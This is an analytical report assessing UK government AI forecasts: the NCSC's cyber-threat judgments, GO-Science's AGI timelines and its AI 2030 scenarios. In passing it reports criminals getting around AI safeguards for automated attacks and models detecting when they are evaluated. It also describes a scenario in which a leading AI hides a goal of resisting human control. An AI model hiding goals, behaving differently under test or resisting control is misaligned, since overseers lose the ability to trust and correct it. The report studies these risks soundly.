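| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks will appear | Unlikely | To 2027 | Open |
| November 2026 | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | Highly likely | By 2028 | Open |

### The 2023 paper on generative AI

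The paper judged that three things probably would not happen, and none of them did. METR's time-horizon measurements are good evidence that progress did not slow. In May 2025, the NCSC still expected that automated hacking would need skilled attackers to stay involved.

Taking the middle of each range gives probabilities of 30, 15 and 30 per cent for three events that did not happen. The average Brier score is then 0.135 on INFER's version of the scale, where answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.5. That is a good result, but three judgments are far too few to show skill. If the three events were independent and the probabilities exactly right, there was a 42 per cent chance that none of them would happen.

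The judgment about less-skilled attackers is harder to assess, because the paper does not specify which attacks they were previously unable to carry out. In November 2026 the NCSC said that the standard tools AI agents were using gave attackers no new capability, though it also described "an uplift in capability" from the software that directs them. On this evidence, AI has made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The public record doesn't show how many novices have done something they could not have done before.

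The wording of some other claims in the paper makes them very hard to disprove. One is that there would "almost certainly" be unanticipated risks. Another is that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, which gives a date but no probability. PHIA warns analysts about words like "might", which let them imply a judgment without making one.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's first two assessments

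The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* appeared on 24 January 2024 and covered the next two years. Besides the judgments in the table above, the NCSC thought that AI would almost certainly make social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) more effective and harder to detect. It considered advanced uses of AI "unlikely to be realised before 2025", and saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had collected enough malware to train an AI model to write more.

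The NCSC said it used the yardstick for every judgment, but it estimated the size of AI's effect on a separate scale that has no numbers. The steps rise from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift", so plain "uplift" means more than "moderate uplift". The NCSC did not apply the scale consistently. In its table, organised criminals and middle-ranking states get "uplift" in social engineering and in stealing data, but in the text most of the same group get only "moderate" uplift in both.

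The main judgment, that attacks would increase in volume and impact, was probably right. In its annual review later that year, the NCSC (2024) wrote that criminals were using AI to increase both. But the NCSC was assessing its own forecast, and its statement includes no estimate of how many attacks would have happened without AI. The NCSC had said that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively, but this is a weak test because attacks can increase for other reasons. The clearest public evidence of a rise dates from autumn 2026, at least eight months after the two-year forecast period ended.

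The NCSC also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", and said this assumption should be kept under review. It was right to state the assumption, but it makes the assessment harder to score because the NCSC did not say what would count as a breakthrough.

The NCSC's second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, drops the assumption and warns instead that "technical surprise is likely". It uses "almost certain" or "almost certainly" nineteen times, counting repetitions, often for claims few people would have disputed, such as that organisations using AI would need to keep their security up to date.

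The less certain judgments are more useful. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and concluded that a divide between protected and vulnerable systems was almost certain. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences failed to keep up. A minister could respond to both judgments by helping the organisations that were falling behind.

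### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

At the start of November 2026, it was unclear whether attackers were using AI much more. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were fixing record numbers of flaws because AI was finding them, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. In the year to the end of August, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). The published totals do not separate out attacks that used AI.

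Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers had combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software that lets AI agents carry out a series of steps and was designed for authorised security testing. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such tool, Artex.

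This closely fits the NCSC's assessment of May 2025. The NCSC had expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial security-testing tools, then sell the results as a service. It had also expected AI to improve existing methods more than it created new ones, and the attackers in 2026 exploited no new weaknesses. Its expectation about avoiding detection has not come true so far. The tools are easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

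The attacks came close to the "fully automated, end-to-end advanced" attacks that the NCSC had called unlikely, but did not meet that description. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they involved automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in quick succession, and that some gave the attackers a foothold that either people or AI agents could use later. The NCSC thought good security practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. The forecast therefore still stands, but with a year to go it looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

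Events have also moved faster than some of the NCSC's public warnings implied. In June 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). Something very similar was under way by that autumn. Horne was not wrong, because he gave 2028 as the latest date rather than the expected one, but a minister who planned on having until then would have been unprepared.

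### The new judgments to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the series to 2028. In its annual review, the NCSC also judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, adds that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their basic goals.

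The judgment about ransomware and critical infrastructure is among the easiest to check because it specifies a kind of event, a probability of 80 to 90 per cent and a date. Investigators would still have to agree on what counts as "AI-powered" malware, and "by 2028" could mean before the start or the end of that year.

The headlines left out the NCSC's estimate of an 80 to 90 per cent chance of attack. The NCSC's own press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), has a headline saying that Britain is "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) used "will" in the headline and "likely" in the summary. On the yardstick, "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent, so someone who read only the news could have thought either that the attack was certain or that it was less probable than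 the NCSC had estimated.

In December 2026 the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The NCSC had given its judgments for the period to 2028 the month before, and PHIA's standards require analysts to explain how a new judgment differs from the last. If the step change has altered any of those probabilities, the next assessment should give the old term for it alongside the new one.

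## What did the Government Office for Science say about AI timelines before Bletchley?

In October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a paper on the future risks of frontier AI in which GO-Science considered when, if ever, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. GO-Science collected other people's estimates, which ranged from 2025 to never, but gave none of its own. It also called numerical forecasting a limited tool and suggested that officials should worry less about AGI and more about particular capabilities.

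### How GO-Science gathered its evidence

GO-Science reviewed published research and consulted experts. In the acknowledgements, it thanked 50 people by name for giving advice, attending workshops or commenting on drafts. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg. One worked at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The academics included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that spring and begun warning about the dangers of AI. They also included Shannon Vallor of Edinburgh and Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who are sceptical of the industry's talk of superhuman machines. GO-Science did not attribute any date or opinion to a named person.

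The Government Office for Science's paper listed 50 people, none of them from a forecasting organisation, although two did foresight work for the OECD. It did not mention Cosmic Bazaar, but Cabinet Office officials contributed to the paper, so its team and Cosmic Bazaar's may have talked.

GO-Science marked the paper as "not a statement of government policy" and invited readers to challenge its conclusions. It warned that many of the paper's references were preprints, which other researchers had not yet reviewed. The paper was an annex to the summit's main discussion paper, which carried a similar disclaimer. The UK government had a separate panel of eight experts comment on the main paper. The panel included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype. Only John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, is listed for both papers.

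### The dates for AGI

| Source | What GO-Science reported |
|---|---|
| Surveys from 2011 to 2022 | A 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2068 |
| Some public surveys and prediction platforms | "Much sooner", with no date |
| Experts GO-Science spoke to | Dates from 2025 to 2070, or never |
| Several people at frontier laboratories | Some form of AGI possible within 5 to 10 years |

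The interviews are the hardest of these to use. GO-Science said that its experts were not a representative sample, but it did not report how many gave each answer, so either one person or ten may have said 2025. The laboratory staff thought AGI was "a possibility" between 2028 and 2033, which could mean anything from a small chance to a strong expectation.

The surveys covered more people, but GO-Science pointed out that they used different questions and definitions, and that some had small samples or unrepresentative respondents. The UK government's main paper gave details of three surveys of machine learning researchers, which each had between 296 and 734 respondents and response rates of only 17 to 20 per cent. The organisers of two of the surveys checked whether their respondents were unrepresentative and found no significant bias, though they could not rule out differences they had not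 measured.

The survey evidence was also going out of date as GO-Science published it. In October 2023 Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. GO-Science could not have known the result, and 2047 still falls inside its range, but that range spans 28 years, so a large change in opinion can occur within it.

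Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, had published more useful figures that January. On average, its members gave AGI a 31 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 50 per cent by 2041 and 63 per cent by 2050. GO-Science did not cite these figures. Its scenarios were set in 2030, so ministers could have used the probability for that year to see roughly how seriously one group of practised forecasters took the most dramatic of them. The figure would have needed a warning about definitions, as the surveys did.

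### What the Metaculus question asked

GO-Science's evidence that prediction platforms expected AGI "much sooner" was a single question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site that anyone can join. A user of the site, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had asked when someone would publicly announce a system that could pass four tests:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
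- score at least 90 per cent on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- match the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

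One system had to do all four. This requires much less than human-level AI as Stein-Perlman and colleagues used the term. A system could pass every test and still be unable to manage a building site, run a school or do most office jobs for a week. But the question is stricter than it looks, because a model that had read hundreds of SAT papers online could get full marks and still break the rule about training data.

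Metaculus also had a question about general AI with harder tests, including some for robots. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reports that in March 2023 the site's forecasters expected the weaker system in a little over two years and the stronger one in about ten, so the choice of question changed the forecast by about eight years. The harder question would have been a fairer comparison with the surveys, and it would still have supported GO-Science's point, since its forecast of about 2033 is well before 2040.

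GO-Science did not print the date Metaculus was forecasting in October 2023. By July 2023 the forecast for the weaker system was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It had been October 2042 about a year earlier, and 2050 in early 2020. A minister deciding how much to rely on the platform would have learned more from that 16-year shift in about a year than from the words "much sooner".

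The forecast for Anthony's question then moved later, reaching 17 October 2027 by the end of October 2025. The event had been about 30 months away in July 2023, and 27 months later it was still about 24 months away. Models improved enormously over that period, so the delay may have had more to do with the question's awkward rules than with disappointment about AI. It is still a poor result for a forecast that looked very precise. The forecast for the sister question, on the stronger kind of AI, was June 2033, close to where it had been in March 2023.

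### The case against forecasting

GO-Science complained, correctly, that forecasts rest on assumptions. It cited three predictions about AI without reporting their results, and two of them illustrate the problem. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* models how growing computing power, and AI's own help with research, would shorten the time between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions that would all have to be met, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities.

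Multiplying probabilities makes the result very sensitive to the inputs. Ten conditions with a 60 per cent chance each give 0.6 per cent overall, while ten at 90 per cent give 35 per cent, so two people who differ moderately about every step can end up nearly sixty times apart. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also defined AGI strictly, as able to do nearly all valuable work at no more than the cost of a person, so their figure and Samotsvety's are estimates of slightly different things.

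Forecasters can reasonably reply that an expert who says "2040" in an interview has also made assumptions about chips, money and regulation, but nobody can see them. Anyone who thinks Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were too pessimistic about the cost of running models can change that number and see how the overall estimate changes. GO-Science could have given ministers both calculations and explained which assumptions made them differ.

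The objection that forecasts may leave out regulation and public attitudes is fair for models based on computing power. It applies much less to crowds of forecasters, who can consider any factor, as they did when answering the question about OpenAI that PHIA shared with INFER.

The Office's concern about narrow expertise has more support. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* collected data on 259 of Metaculus's AI questions. A quarter of the way through its lifetime, the median question in the site's AI section had attracted 12 predictions, against 39 for the others. Such a small group of volunteers may all have similar backgrounds and read the same blogs. About 1,700 people had forecast on weakly general AI by late 2025, but a large crowd can also share one outlook.

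GO-Science's last criticism of quantitative forecasting was that it often underestimates or overestimates technological progress. It cited no source, though evidence was available. The UK government's main paper said that recent progress had greatly surpassed experts' predictions in many areas and fallen short in others. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded 32 milestones from an expert survey. For example, the experts had expected AI to provide phone banking as well as a human by 2022, but it had not done so when the magazine checked.

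Errors in both directions are not in themselves a reason to distrust a forecasting method, because an unbiased forecaster will be too early about half the time and too late the other half. A forecaster who always errs in the same direction has a worse problem, although it is easier to correct. A minister needs to know how large the errors are and whether another method would produce smaller ones.

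GO-Science did not make that comparison, and its references suggest the opposite. It supported its point about narrow expertise by citing *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), which found quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones. It cited a study of the accuracy of military technology forecasts only to show that forecasting is widely used. It did not cite *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, July 2023), which examined the bias and accuracy of a set of AI forecasts.

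GO-Science said that forecasts were stronger when combined with qualitative insight, so it did not reject forecasting outright. However, the paper contains plenty of qualitative insight and hardly any forecasts.

### Capabilities instead of AGI

GO-Science thought that a focus on AGI "may not be productive". It reasoned that the danger from a model depends on what it can do and how people use it, not on how many human tasks it can match. A future model that far surpassed people at some tasks but lagged behind at others could do great harm, even though few experts would call it AGI. Experts also define AGI differently, so they would probably dispute any claim to have built it.

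GO-Science therefore organised the paper around capabilities. To become more general, it said, models would need better memory, planning, reasoning and accuracy, more autonomy, a better understanding of the physical world and some ability to improve themselves after release. It acknowledged that most definitions of AGI require these same capabilities. Officials who tracked them would also be tracking progress towards AGI, without having to define it.

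This approach suits threats such as hacking, where one strong skill can be enough, but it suits the labour market less well. If AI takes over only accountancy, accountants can retrain for other office work. If it can do nearly all office work, they have far fewer jobs to move into. That danger comes from the system's breadth, so an official who watched skills one at a time could miss it.

The other weakness is that GO-Science put almost no dates on the capabilities, saying it was unclear which would arrive and when. A single capability is much easier to forecast than AGI because someone can measure it. For example, GO-Science noted that GPT-4 had scored in the bottom fifth on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics competition. It could have asked a crowd of forecasters for the probability that a model would reach the top tenth by the end of 2025. GO-Science recommended finding metrics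 to monitor the capabilities it had listed, but it did not suggest forecasting those metrics.

### What the main summit paper kept

The UK government also issued its discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), as a PDF, with a subtitle about "the need for further research into AI risk". Officials said the paper concentrated on evidence for risks. That focus helps explain why its account of timing differs from the annex's.

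| Subject | GO-Science's annex | Main discussion paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Several laboratory staff think some form of AGI possible in 5 to 10 years | Leading companies believe they may succeed this decade |
| Surveys of researchers | 50% chance by dates between 2040 and 2068 | In some, the median researcher gives more than a 10% chance by 2035 |
| Forecasts from trends | Cited without results | Some give more than a 10% chance by 2035 |
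| Prediction platforms | "Much sooner" | Not mentioned |
| Doubters | Some experts think AGI impossible | Many other researchers, if not most, do not expect it within twenty years |
| Companies' motives | Commercial interests are highly likely to influence what they say | Not mentioned |

The two sets of survey figures are consistent, since a researcher can give human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2035 and a 50 per cent chance by 2060. The earlier date is arguably better for planning against a serious risk, because a government would want to be ready well before the chance reached 50 per cent. But someone who read only the main paper would not have learned that the surveys put the 50 per cent date at least 17 years away.

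In the main paper, the UK government also included the companies' optimism but left out GO-Science's warning about the motives behind it. The warning was one of the most useful points in the annex and would have added only one sentence. To balance the optimism, the government said that many researchers did not expect such systems within twenty years and that earlier predictions of imminent breakthroughs had often failed. However, "do not expect" is vague, because it also covers a researcher who put the chance at 45 per cent by 2043.

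In the main paper, officials wrote that many experts thought the likelihood of existential risk was "very low", and they left out the annex's phrase "highly unlikely". They were more confident about near-term progress. GO-Science had attached conditions to its prediction that models would become more capable, but officials wrote in the main paper's conclusion that the trends behind recent growth "will continue for the next several years".

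The main paper also used numbers more readily. It argued that developers would probably need new approaches to keep up the recent rate of growth after 2030, because a single training run would cost hundreds of billions of pounds. A footnote starts from a reported $50 million for GPT-4 and triples the cost every year for seven years to reach $150 billion, but the correct result is about $109 billion. Readers can find and correct this error because the footnote gives its assumptions, which they can't do with a phrase like "much sooner".

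### How the capability expectations look in 2026

In 2023 GO-Science wrote that more capable AI agents were "expected to require substantial research", including work on planning, memory and self-correction. The best-known agent at the time, AutoGPT, often got stuck in loops. By February 2026 the time horizon that METR measures on software tasks had reached 12 hours. The research may well have been substantial, so the expectation was not wrong. But the research took little more than two years, and a minister reading that phrase in 2023 could easily have imagined it would take a decade.

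The prediction about mathematics has the same weakness, and it is easier to see. GO-Science reported that some experts expected models to "solve more complex mathematics". In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The prediction came true, but it would also have come true if models had only moved from the bottom fifth of a school competition to the middle.

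GO-Science did better when it was specific. It suggested that future models might detect when they were being tested, and counted this among the riskier capabilities because a model that behaved differently under test could conceal harmful traits. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). GO-Science had warned officials three years earlier about this problem, which makes safety tests harder to interpret.

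Most of the experts consulted also thought that open-source models would not catch up with the leading laboratories' models, and open models do still trail the best commercial ones. This is less reassuring than it might have seemed in 2023, because the attackers whom the NCSC described in November 2026 were using cheap open models, which were useful to them without being the best available.

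## How are the government's AI 2030 scenarios made, and why do they carry no probabilities?

In its 2023 risk paper, GO-Science listed capabilities that officials should watch but put almost no dates on them. To describe the future as a whole, it wrote scenarios for 2030, which it rewrote in 2026. Neither set gives the probability of any scenario. GO-Science defends this choice on principle, but for more than twenty years writers on forecasting, climate and energy have argued against leaving probabilities out of scenarios.

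### From 32 combinations to five stories

In GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), officials set out a method with four stages. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed.

Officials began by listing 27 things that were important to the future of AI and hard to predict, such as investment, public sentiment and global conflict. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate.

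They then gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, these ranged from AI that only answered requests under human supervision to an early form of AGI that set its own goals and acted in the physical world without human input. Officials admitted that these either-or choices were unrealistic, but using two outcomes for each of the five uncertainties limited the possibilities to 32 combinations.

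To shorten the list, officials compared each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties, which makes 40 pairs, and looked for pairs that could hardly occur together. Ruling out one pair removes up to eight combinations. If officials decided, say, that people would never make heavy use of weak AI, that would remove all eight combinations with low capability and high use, whatever happened to ownership, safety and cooperation. Four such judgments can be enough to reduce the 32 combinations to the 13 that remained.

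Experts voted on the 13 scenarios to help pick five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", not the five most likely. A dull future that most of them expected could have lost to an unlikely one that would test policy harder. This makes sense for a testing tool, but it means the five can't be read as the experts' best guesses.

Finally, officials wrote a story for each of the five scenarios and put back the middle values they had ignored while counting. GO-Science called a scenario plausible if the experts generally felt it could happen, a much weaker claim than that it probably would. The stories leave out any new action by the British government so that departments can test their own ideas in each scenario. They also exclude largely favourable futures, because most of the experts thought reaching one would take government action.

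### The 2023 set

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). In Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers release powerful open-source models that cause serious harm through accidents and misuse. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, one system may have become so general that nobody can test it across all its uses. In AI Disappoints, investors are looking for the next big thing.

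The scenarios deliberately leave out favourable futures, so cooperation between countries never scores above 3. Officials therefore had no scenario for testing a policy that depends on a strong international agreement, even though Britain was hosting a summit to seek cooperation at the time.

Officials worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for that summit, and GO-Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* included scenarios to 2030 in October 2023. The full report is dated January 2024, but the government put it online only in April 2025, so outsiders waited about 15 months to see the complete method and evidence. GO-Science had warned that parts of the work might soon become dated, and by June 2026 some had. It was then describing AI systems that had developed from passive chatbots into agents able to plan and carry out long tasks, so the low extreme of the 2023 scenarios, in which AI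 only answers requests, was no longer a possible future.

### What changed in June 2026

GO-Science produced the second set with AISI and DSIT. Thirteen departments and other government bodies took part in workshops, and 16 outside experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, reviewed the work or gave advice. GO-Science says it used the same method as for the first set. Its account of the update covers a rewritten evidence base, workshops and peer review, but mentions no second vote.

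Reviewers objected that the 2023 set did not separate how widely people use AI from its effect on jobs, so GO-Science made labour displacement a sixth critical uncertainty. This allows for a world in which AI is widely used and most people keep their jobs, roughly as in Augmented Growth. Officials also moved constraints such as shortages of computing power from "ownership" to "capability", and renamed "safety" to "security".

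| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
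| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the scenario narratives. An annex to the same report gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3, a small error that could confuse a department building its own version.

The capability scores of 1, 3 and 5 correspond to three trajectories in which, by 2030, progress has slowed, continued or sharply accelerated. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, a fall in the AI market holds back growth, and AI spreads about as gradually as electricity did. In Open Frontier, AI is just as capable, but conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of computing power, free downloadable models nearly catch up with the best commercial ones, and criminals and hostile states use them in cyberattacks that run for weeks. In Take-Off, AI automates AI research and improves very fast. The leading system has developed a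 goal of resisting human control and hides it. Governments in an arms race dismiss the warnings and let it run critical infrastructure.

GO-Science changed its capability scale between the 2023 and 2026 scenarios. A score of 1 now means AI that writes nearly all code and completes some technical tasks that would take an experienced person days. The average score fell from 3.6 to 2.6, and an official who compared the two tables without reading the definitions would conclude that the 2026 scenarios describe less capable AI, when GO-Science meant the opposite.

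Several changes make the new set more consistent. GO-Science raised the score for AI use in the 2023 scenario of mass job losses from a middling 3 to a 5, because so many firms would have to adopt AI for the losses to occur. It merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two overlapped. It added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, which departs from the 2023 rule against favourable futures. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn because GO-Science now thought AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint".

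### How the health department used them

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) suggests three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they test a policy against all five scenarios and note where it fails. They can also test how a plan would fare after a shock, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone had relied on. GO-Science tells officials to ask what they would have to measure to know which future they were approaching, and leaves the choice of measures to them.

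The report's one worked case comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. Its officials decided that the question for the health service was how Britain would use, govern and profit from advanced AI. They therefore treated high capability as a baseline and kept only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. They adapted the other uncertainties to health, so that global cooperation, for example, was partly about whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it. They extended each scenario further into the future and considered what it would mean for the health and care systems, patients, staff and equality. They used interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to test whether the results were credible. The published case describes the method but gives no findings.

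The baseline was reasonable given how fast AI had improved, and it saved the department from spending time on scenarios it considered irrelevant. But dropping Slow Burn removed the scenario with the least use of AI. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and legal and safety worries limit what hospitals let it do. All three scenarios the department kept score 4 or 5 for adoption. A plan that relied on AI to free up nurses' time could succeed in all three and still fail if patients refused to deal with machines.

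Such opposition could arise even if AI were highly capable. GO-Science acknowledges that law, culture or the way organisations work could keep adoption of capable AI low, but none of the five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. The health department could have filled this gap by combining the technology in Augmented Growth with the public attitudes in Slow Burn.

GO-Science declined to say which of the five scenarios were likely, but the first department it showcases made its own judgment and set two of them aside.

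### Why GO-Science leaves the odds out

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its report. It distinguishes risk, where analysts can calculate the chances, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown. It says that uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities".

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. A probability does not resolve uncertainty about tomorrow's weather either, but it helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. Data also continually narrows uncertainty about AI, which is why GO-Science had to rewrite its scenarios after three years.

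The design of the scenarios gives GO-Science better reasons for leaving out probabilities. The five scenarios overlap, and the real future could mix them or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent. Six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, give 15,625 possible combinations, and the chance of any exact one is tiny. The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new. In its 2023 report GO-Science called it "implausible" to imagine that, so it would have had to put the chance of any of those scenarios happening exactly as written close to zero.

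None of these reasons applies to the three capability trajectories. Overall, progress by 2030 will have either slowed, continued or accelerated. British policy has little influence on which happens, because American and Chinese companies do most frontier AI work. GO-Science could have asked forecasters for three probabilities that add up to 100%, one for each trajectory, and left the stories without any. Officials would first have had to define the boundaries between trajectories more clearly, since the scenarios use only the scores 1, 3 and 5 and a real outcome could fall between them.

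GO-Science does make some judgments of likelihood. In 2023 it listed "wildcards", such as a movement for the rights of AI systems, that it considered possible but not likely by 2030. In 2026 it wrote that the dominance of a few large companies at the frontier was "likely to continue or increase further". Open Frontier depends on the reverse, with many companies and countries competing. If "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent, as it does on the intelligence community's yardstick, then the central feature of Open Frontier has at most a 25 to 45 per cent chance. GO-Science does not say that it used the yardstick, so these figures are only a guide. Ministers short of time will miss odds that they have to work out in this way.

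### What the critics say

Planners in other fields build scenarios in much the same way. CFG, a European think tank, began its AI scenarios with a list of 25 factors and compared this step with methods used by the oil company Shell and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The argument over probabilities began earlier in those fields.

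In 2000 the IPCC published scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely. In *What is "dangerous" climate change?*, published the following year, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would need probabilities to decide how much to spend, and that if experts didn't supply them, people who knew less would make up their own. The health department did a mild version of this when it decided which AI scenarios to keep, though its officials had good reasons and stated them. A department that quietly ignored Take-Off because it sounded like science fiction would also be substituting its own estimate of the probabilities.

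Granger Morgan and David Keith, who work on energy policy, added a psychological objection in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008). Each added detail makes a story seem more probable to most readers but actually makes it less probable. Reading about one detailed route to an outcome also makes it harder to imagine other routes.

Take-Off shows how quickly added detail makes a scenario less likely. In this scenario, by 2030 AI has surpassed experts, the leading American companies have joined a partnership with their government, China has nationalised its AI industry, the best system is hiding its goals, and unemployment is above recession levels. If each of these five developments had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent, while the chance of the first alone would still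 be 50 per cent. Readers could wrongly dismiss the part that matters most because the whole story seems far-fetched, or expect all the rest because they find the story gripping.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario outside government, ran into a related problem. Published in April 2025, it told a month-by-month story of AI overtaking people. That November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. This supports the worry that a vivid story fixes a date in people's minds, but the confusion arose even though they had probabilities.

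Because AI 2027 included numbers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could check their work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the pace AI 2027 described, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Nobody can grade GO-Science's scenarios this way, although some of their details could be checked. In the Transformation Economy scenario, for example, downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by around 18 months.

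### What defenders of plain scenarios can reply

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, answered Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities suit natural systems, which scientists can observe repeatedly, better than societies, whose future depends on choices people have yet to make. The same is true of AI, since there are no past societies with advanced AI from which to estimate how often governments nationalise it.

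Forecasters usually answer that a probability can express a degree of belief as well as a frequency, and that decision-makers need one either way. A minister who spends nothing on preparing for Take-Off has acted as though its chance were low, and writing the probability down at least lets other people dispute it.

A more practical defence of leaving out probabilities is that long-range odds are unstable. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 story. A government report that included such a figure could be out of date before officials approved it. But GO-Science already updates its scenarios, and it could publish odds separately and revise them more often than the scenarios.

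Even specialists make mistakes when they attach numbers to scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, asked each member of its panel to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid AI progress as the best match for what had happened by 2030. The average expert expected 23 per cent to choose "rapid", which the institute first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that 30 per cent of colleagues would choose "slow" and 70 per cent "moderate" would answer 30 and 70, despite giving "slow" no chance of winning. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the panel.

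Critics also complained that AI in the slow scenario was much better than AI in 2025, so panellists who expected almost no progress had no suitable option. GO-Science's slowest trajectory also requires substantial progress, so if it asked a crowd to divide 100 per cent between its five scenarios, it would face the same complaint and would need to add a "none of these" option.

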